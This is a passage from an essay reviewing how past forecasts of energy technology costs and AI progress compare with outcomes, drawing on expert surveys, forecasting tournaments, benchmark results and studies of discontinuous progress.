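Official forecasters repeatedly underestimated solar installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph of the main scenario in yearly outlooks from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Each outlook projected that yearly installations would stay at about their current level. Installations grew each year, and the next outlook started from the higher figure and again projected little change. Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. According to PV Tech, a trade publication, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that installations would level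 off at 120–125 gigawatts a year through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020 despite the pandemic.

More recently, the IEA cut its forecast for renewable power by 5%, mainly because it expected less new solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It still expected 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2025 and 2030. That averages 600 gigawatts a year over six years, about what it expected for 2025 alone, so the forecast for annual additions is once again nearly flat.

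Assuming that solar installations would keep growing at the same exponential rate would also have been a mistake, because the predicted growth was far too fast. Farmer and Lafond noted that this extrapolation implied solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of all energy. They had warned that production strays from exponential growth more readily than cost does, and they gave no error range. Extrapolating solar's cost over much the same years gave a smaller error, predicting a decline somewhat slower than the actual one.

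### Experts against models

People remember solar forecasts because they failed so badly, so a fair comparison of experts and trend lines needs other technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from earlier studies that had asked specialists for future costs with ranges, a method called expert elicitation. The trend forecasts came from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data from before each forecast. The paper checked both sets of forecasts against costs in 2019.

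The trend-based models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one researcher's institute, adds that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods predicted higher costs than actually occurred for five of the six.

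The researchers think new policies and market forces across the energy sector sped up progress. If so, the five surprises are closer to one shared surprise than to five separate ones. They looked no more than ten years ahead, and they caution against concluding that models usually beat experts. Farmer and Lafond's larger sample suggests that trend forecasts don't generally underestimate progress over that horizon.

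The experts' ranges were also too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. In energy, experts therefore needed an earlier median and a wider range, the two corrections that forecasters A and B needed separately.

Battery prices fell faster than experts forecast, without breaking from their earlier trend. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. Costs had closely followed Wright's law, falling by 28% with each doubling of production.

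One explanation for such caution is that experts fear ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. But experts do learn from their misses. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni et al., 2016) asked 163 wind specialists in 2015 to forecast costs, which then fell far faster than they had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that by 2020 experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier group had forecast. Lowering the 2020 forecasts further to account for the 2015 error would have corrected for it twice.

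### Technologies that did not get cheaper

By contrast, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the decades covered by Farmer and Lafond's data. For decades, forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. They overestimated progress, as Strauss had when he promised electricity "too cheap to meter". A trend line through the rising costs would have warned buyers better than the experts did.

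Many other costs have hardly moved. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, after adjusting for inflation, because better equipment has only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture has been used commercially in oil production for 50 years and has not become cheaper. Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies belong in this group, and that only a few show rapid, sustained improvement. Even some of those few have setbacks. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* forecasts about a quarter less growth in offshore wind than the previous year's forecast did, partly because of rising costs.

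Experts underestimated how quickly the costs of solar, wind and batteries would fall, and were too optimistic about nuclear power. Vested interests may explain some of that optimism, but the pattern also has a possible statistical explanation. Under Kahneman and Tversky's formula, forecasters should move an estimate towards the class average when past predictions have been unreliable. Energy experts seem to have expected moderate improvement from every technology, as if its own record were a poor guide to its future. But the rate of change is quite persistent for technologies with long cost records, so the experts moved their estimates too far towards the average. Using solar's surprises to correct forecasts of nuclear costs would have made those forecasts worse.

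### Leaps above the trend

If technologies often leapt far above their trends, extending those trends would be a poor way to prepare for the future. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searches for such leaps and measures each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years of progress.

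The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that they judged, by eye, that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others to find cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, and then found data to measure them.

The 38 trends studied contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the large jumps were robust. These came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends.

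| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
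| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that the chosen measure did not capture. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly about as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. By then they were about four times as fast as the ships. Someone could have predicted the jump from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from past Atlantic crossings. Nuclear weapons are harder to predict from trends because they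 depended on a newly discovered source of energy.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along a steeper, accelerating curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it went looking for jumps, so that figure does not apply to all technologies. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. On average, it found about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years, or a 1% chance in a decade. At that rate, a jump in any particular technology is unlikely, but 50 independent trends would have about a 40% chance of at least one in a decade.

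Jumps measured in years of progress are harder to achieve in fast-moving fields. When progress is slow, as with the height of buildings in ancient Egypt, one ambitious project can equal centuries of progress. For a measure that doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement. The study covered two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest up to 2012, and neither had a ten-year jump. This is only mildly reassuring, because a system three years ahead of its trend could matter a great deal without counting as a jump.

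Lasting changes in the rate of progress may be a bigger problem for trend forecasters than single jumps. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow, and forecasts from a line fitted to the old data would continue to be too slow. Space launch may be a recent example. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely but have fallen faster with experience since about 2010.

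### What a surprised expert is evidence of

There is a good case for preferring a trend line when the record is long, uses a consistent unit, and measures the quantity being forecast. The case is weaker when the record is short or the forecast is about a different quantity, such as solar panels' share of the world's energy rather than their cost. A rising test score must also level off eventually if it cannot exceed 100%. New technologies may have no trend to extend, so analysts have to choose a model with little data. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, reasonable models can give very different costs even with the same learning rate.

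*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at forecasting costs but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. Analysts can then use these judgements to find technologies of similar complexity and base their forecast on how quickly those technologies' costs have fallen, a method called reference class forecasting.

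Battery prices stayed on their trend line and still reached the experts' 2050 level 26 years early. Forecasters who had relied on those experts should have switched to the trend line, which would have changed their forecasts substantially, but those already using it had no reason to change theirs. Forecasting faster progress than the trend requires evidence that outcomes are beating it, as costs did for five of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied.

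## Were AI forecasts too slow before 2021?

In November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told an audience of operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. He and Newell published the talk the following year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the talk's four forecasts and checked how far the field had got.

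| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Computers helped people prove major theorems from the 1970s, and AI systems have recently proved important ones largely by themselves |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Decades late, though the year depends on which critics count |
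| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Has not happened |

All four forecasts were too fast. The one about psychology failed outright. Simon's forecast about chess came true, but it took 40 years instead of ten.

In 1960 a chess program built by Simon's group lost to a ten-year-old novice, and in 1965 Dreyfus reported that no program could play even amateur chess. Simon's optimism was not unusual among his colleagues. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They did not, and Dreyfus blamed such errors on extrapolating from easy early successes.

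Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers usually date this prediction to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960. He also found that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment. The prediction was still far too fast, since machines cannot do all human work more than 40 years after either deadline.

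The most extreme forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own published forecast, from 1967, was vaguer. He wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation, which was also too fast if a generation is about 25 years.

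Most computer scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American specialists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. No such system existed by 2022, so the last group was right and the others had expected it too early.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that predictions about technology are usually far too conservative because people extend a straight line while technology grows exponentially. But he did not apply this to human-level AI. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, and his forecast has held up much better than Simon's.

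### Funding collapses

Governments paid for much of this research, and some cut funding when the results disappointed them. In 1966 an American committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government stopped funding it after spending about $20 million. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government withdrew support from AI research at most universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had hoped for a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but got one that recognised words only in a particular order. In 1974 it cancelled the contract, worth $3 million a year.

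The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues' promises. He said they felt they could not promise DARPA less than in their previous proposal, so they promised more. The planners Flyvbjerg studied had the same incentive to distort their figures.

A funding cut is a poor measure of how far a field has fallen short. Although people often call this period the first "AI winter", the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of its main American society nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978.

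Haigh thinks the real winter followed the 1980s boom, when companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow task. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and a later column in Communications of the ACM describes a slump lasting two decades. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about commercial products rather than human-level AI. In 1984, researchers who remembered the earlier promises warned of a crash, so at least some insiders forecast it correctly.

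### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a much larger set of forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster considered such AI 50% likely if one was given.

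The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years, but many were a similar number of years after the forecast was made. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at this than anyone else. They thought this unsurprising because experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback on their judgements, which is impossible for forecasts of human-level AI.

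The data don't support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) misread a spreadsheet when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person reached the forecast, and one of its labels was "expert authority". Kurzweil therefore counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

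Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, but these percentages are based on small numbers. In Armstrong's recount, every group except the "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though the preference was weak among ordinary AI researchers.

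The collection also over-represents enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of 65 predictions that excludes duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person. People who volunteered a public prediction gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people surveyed. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews.

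The cleaned data includes six predictions made before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, so they were too fast. Most of the other predictions can't be checked yet, because the median predicted date is 2037.

Forecasters who always predict that an event is the same number of years away can err in both directions. If they always say 20 years and the event happens in 2040, their forecasts from before 2020 will be too fast and those from after 2020 will be too slow. Someone looking back from 2019 would find decades of excessive optimism, just before the forecasts became too slow. In the cleaned data, predictions from before and after 2000 do look ahead by similar numbers of years, though most were made within 20 years of each other.

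### Speech recognition and driverless cars

The history of speech recognition fits this pattern. Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that in the 1990s he and many colleagues were convinced that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. They repeated that forecast every year for decades, which he remembers with some embarrassment.

Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, was perhaps the most persistent optimist about speech recognition. In 2005 the blogger Matthew Paul Thomas collected Gates's public predictions since 1997. Depending on the prediction, speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. According to Pieraccini, meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

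But by 2016, forecasts of speech recognition had become too slow. AI researchers surveyed that year gave a median date of 2026 for software that could transcribe speech in a variety of accents as well as a person. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander judged that AI had reached that level in 2022.

Companies made similar promises about driverless cars in the 2010s. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous car in commercial ride services by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

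Brin's forecast came closest. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, started giving rides with a safety driver to selected residents of the Phoenix area in 2017. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Brin was right if rides with a safety driver count, and three years too early if they don't. Ford gave up on its driverless venture in 2022. By spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in parts of a few American cities. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in the passenger seat.

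All three promises came from companies with cars or shares to sell, so they are weak evidence about independent forecasters. How accurate the promises look also depends heavily on their wording. A car that could drive itself around a Phoenix suburb arrived within a few years of Brin's date, but a fleet of the size Musk promised was far from ready in 2020.

Sceptics made large errors too. In July 1997, weeks after Deep Blue's victory, an astrophysicist who played Go told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

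### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences to forecast 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. About a fifth of those she contacted replied, 352 in all. Their forecasts are better evidence than old promises because Grace chose the questions in advance and surveyed ordinary researchers as well as famous ones.

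When Alexander scored their median dates in 2023, he counted six milestones that had come earlier than forecast and six that had come later or were overdue. The exact split depends on how he treated differences of a year or so. These are some of his examples:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached, by Alexander's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
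| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | Not by mid-2023 |

The researchers were better at forecasting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. By Alexander's dates, their median forecasts put 11 of the 32 milestones in 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached 11 by then, but only five milestones were in both groups. The researchers expected games and household tasks too soon, and several language tasks too late.

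A tally that came out even in 2023 could not include the largest errors, because nobody could yet tell whether those forecasts were too slow. The median forecasts had AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a famously hard university mathematics contest, in 2051 and proving theorems fit for the best mathematics journals in 2066. AI has since done both, decades before those dates.

Alexander also doubts that the researchers had firm views. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked about every *occupation*. He suspects that many respondents named a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, and that the 2016 forecasts could have looked accurate by luck. The 2022 repeat of the survey produced forecasts that were much too slow.

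### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where users forecast events and earn points for accuracy. By July 2021, it had resolved 64 questions relevant to the pace or safety of AI development. There were three kinds of questions, and those about the date of an event were the easiest to misread.

In six of the seven date questions that had been settled, the event happened earlier than forecast, but this count, like the average for the RAND forecasts that came true, leaves out events that had not happened. Across all 41 date questions, users had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by July 2021, and only two of them had happened, or three on a generous reading. By this measure, the forecasts were, if anything, slightly too fast.

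Sixteen questions had numerical answers, such as how many computers would reach a given speed. Eight answers implied faster or less safe development than users had forecast, and eight implied slower or safer development. But only two answers fell in the middle half of the forecast range. With well-calibrated forecasts, about eight would have, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 500 if the questions were independent.

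Like the invented forecaster B, these users needed wider ranges rather than a shift in one direction. One of the few things they forecast well was the number of research papers on a topic, which they could estimate by extending a trend.

The remaining 41 questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, typically within a few months. The forecasts implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. Some did not happen because nobody tried, or because a team reached the technical standard but never submitted the paper that the question required. If the forecast probabilities were right and the questions were independent, a shortfall that large would have a 2.5% chance. But a slow year for AI would affect many questions at once, which makes the shortfall weaker evidence that the forecasts were too high.

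Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar overall result for a later set of questions, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The 69 forecasts he scored showed no bias when pooled, but those of test scores were too slow, while those of computing power and numbers of papers were too fast. He doubts that all of the computing and paper questions measure AI progress, since the computing questions included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

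### Expectations at the end of 2020

Someone reviewing the record at the end of 2020, before Alexander's and Prieto's scores were available, would have known that Simon's deadlines had passed long ago and that Musk's million robotaxis had not appeared. The median dates for four milestones in Grace's survey had arrived, and by Alexander's dating AI had reached only one of them, poker. The main evidence that forecasts were too slow was AlphaGo and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year.

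Forecasts of human-level AI were also unstable. Alexander reports that after GPT-3, Metaculus users cut their estimate for one version of general AI from 2055 to 2033, then raised it by about 15 years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated 2052 from trends in computing power and spending. None of these central estimates fell within the next five years, and the history of missed deadlines gave no reason to make them earlier.

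A careful reader of this record would probably have widened the ranges on AI forecasts and either kept the medians the same or moved them slightly later. Over the next three years, AI reached ten more of the milestones in Grace's survey, six of them four or five years before the researchers' median dates. Moving those six forecasts later to correct for past hype would have made them less accurate.

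## Has AI outrun forecasts since 2021?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four tests. One test, MATH, contains problems from mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two measure how well AI recognises actions in videos and identifies what pictures show after someone has subtly altered them to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 in each of the next four years.

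| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too slow |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too slow |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too slow |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too fast |

The forecasters also gave ranges, and the scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the 90% ranges.

These forecasters had not been unusually cautious. They expected a score of 52% on MATH by 2025, which seemed high to Steinhardt, whose group had created the test. AI almost reached that score three years early. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast what AI would score on MATH in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that AI would do better by then than it did in June 2022.

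The MATH forecast proved too low only because Google released Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The size of the error is also a little misleading, because a record score cannot fall. The record was 6.9% when the forecast was made, so the forecast could be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as many as 87.

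Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, including his own, in *AI forecasting two years in*. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had published a probability distribution for each score in July 2022. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so he had predicted slightly too much progress. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile, so he had predicted slightly too little progress on that test.

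Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, or slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters could still change their forecasts a month after Steinhardt published his, and he had publicly called their MMLU forecast too low. The MATH result fell within their range, but they again missed MMLU by a wide margin. So within a year of the first miss, two of the three sets of forecasts showed no consistent bias, although two scores are very little evidence.

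Steinhardt had combined the trend with an inside view, listing the improvements that might raise the MATH score and how many points each might add. Most of those improvements happened, but he had forgotten that new models would train on more data and that a new model could be worse than an old one in some respects.

The MMLU result surprised forecasters partly because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's record score secret. One participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew the score many months before the public did. The other forecasters were therefore partly predicting a result that already existed.

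### The 2022 tournament

While Steinhardt was preparing his own forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results before they happened.

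| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for something that happened does not prove that the forecaster was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The olympiad result alone could be bad luck for the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, and for the experts, who gave it 8.6%. Low probabilities for many events that happened are harder to explain that way.

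The percentages for test scores are best read as the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached, because any exact score is very unlikely. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure, not 100%, since actual scores would fall above their median forecast about half the time. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters were much further below it than the experts.

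The olympiad question may also make the averages look worse than they should. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and the question had an answer by mid-2025 only because AI reached that standard in July. If AI had failed, the question would probably still be open and left out of the averages. The other three questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. Their averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which are still too low.

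Some participants already knew that AI had beaten earlier forecasts. One cited the first round of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not anticipated Minerva's result, which came out around then. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva before submitting them. By the final stage, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's own forecast. Participants could therefore correct for the first surprise, and many did, but as a group they corrected too little.

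Climate technology progressed more slowly than the tournament's participants forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

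These errors are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally underestimate technological progress. The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the 38 questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The MATH score changed quickly, so the no-change rule would have failed badly on it. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

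### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP surveys its members every month, whereas the tournament collected forecasts only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

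In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. By June 2026, AI had reached 87% on the same three tiers of the test, passing the median expert's forecast for 2030 at least three and a half years early. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the panel mostly gave similar answers, so specialist knowledge seems to have made little difference to their forecasts.

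The panel also estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match the world in 2030. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI stayed close to its 2025 abilities, and 23% to the fastest, in which progress was very rapid. Nobody can fully score that forecast yet, but the slow scenario already looks much less likely than 28%.

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in his scorecard of October 2026 he compares his forecasts with other members'. He had expected more progress than most of them on FrontierMath and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

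| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |

Todd forecast two test scores for a date 16 months away, and AI beat both within about five months. He says the forecasts were rushed. Progress on FrontierMath did not surprise everyone, since Epoch AI found that participants in the AI Digest survey had predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly. Todd's time-horizon forecast seemed on track in October. Overall, he counts three panel forecasts that fell within his ranges and two clear misses, both too slow. He also reviewed the numbers in his March 2025 article, which critics accused of repeating company hype, and found about three on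 track and three or four too slow.

Todd's review has the same timing problem as the olympiad question. A forecast for the end of 2026 or for 2030 can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted score, because the record score can't go down, but it can't be shown to be too fast until the date arrives. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines therefore reveals the slow ones first. This can exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated AI, but the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still too slow.

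Many of the forecasts that expected progress too soon came from people who run AI companies. Todd found that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but some of their most specific claims were clearly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent public predictions about AI. Five were settled by September 2026, and only one of those came true, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. Among the misses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site looks for the most attention-getting predictions, so its list favors bold ones, and five cases are too few for a meaningful success rate.

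The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster measurable progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. Progress since early 2025 has therefore been faster than most experts forecast, but slower than forecast by those who expected the most.

By spring 2026 the panel expected somewhat more impact from AI than it had in 2025. LEAP asked in 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. Most people's forecasts barely changed, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Assuming that AI matches strong professionals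 at nearly all non-physical work this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

### Research mathematics

The largest recorded surprise concerns previously unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, the group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast, published in 2026, was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

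In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Todd reports that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

The survey's method could account for part of the error. In the previous edition, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each researcher about only four of 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get a median date.

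When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents asked to name years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. If the wording had also doubled the forecast wait for a Millennium-level solution, halving that wait would give a date of about 2039, which is still more than 12 years too late.

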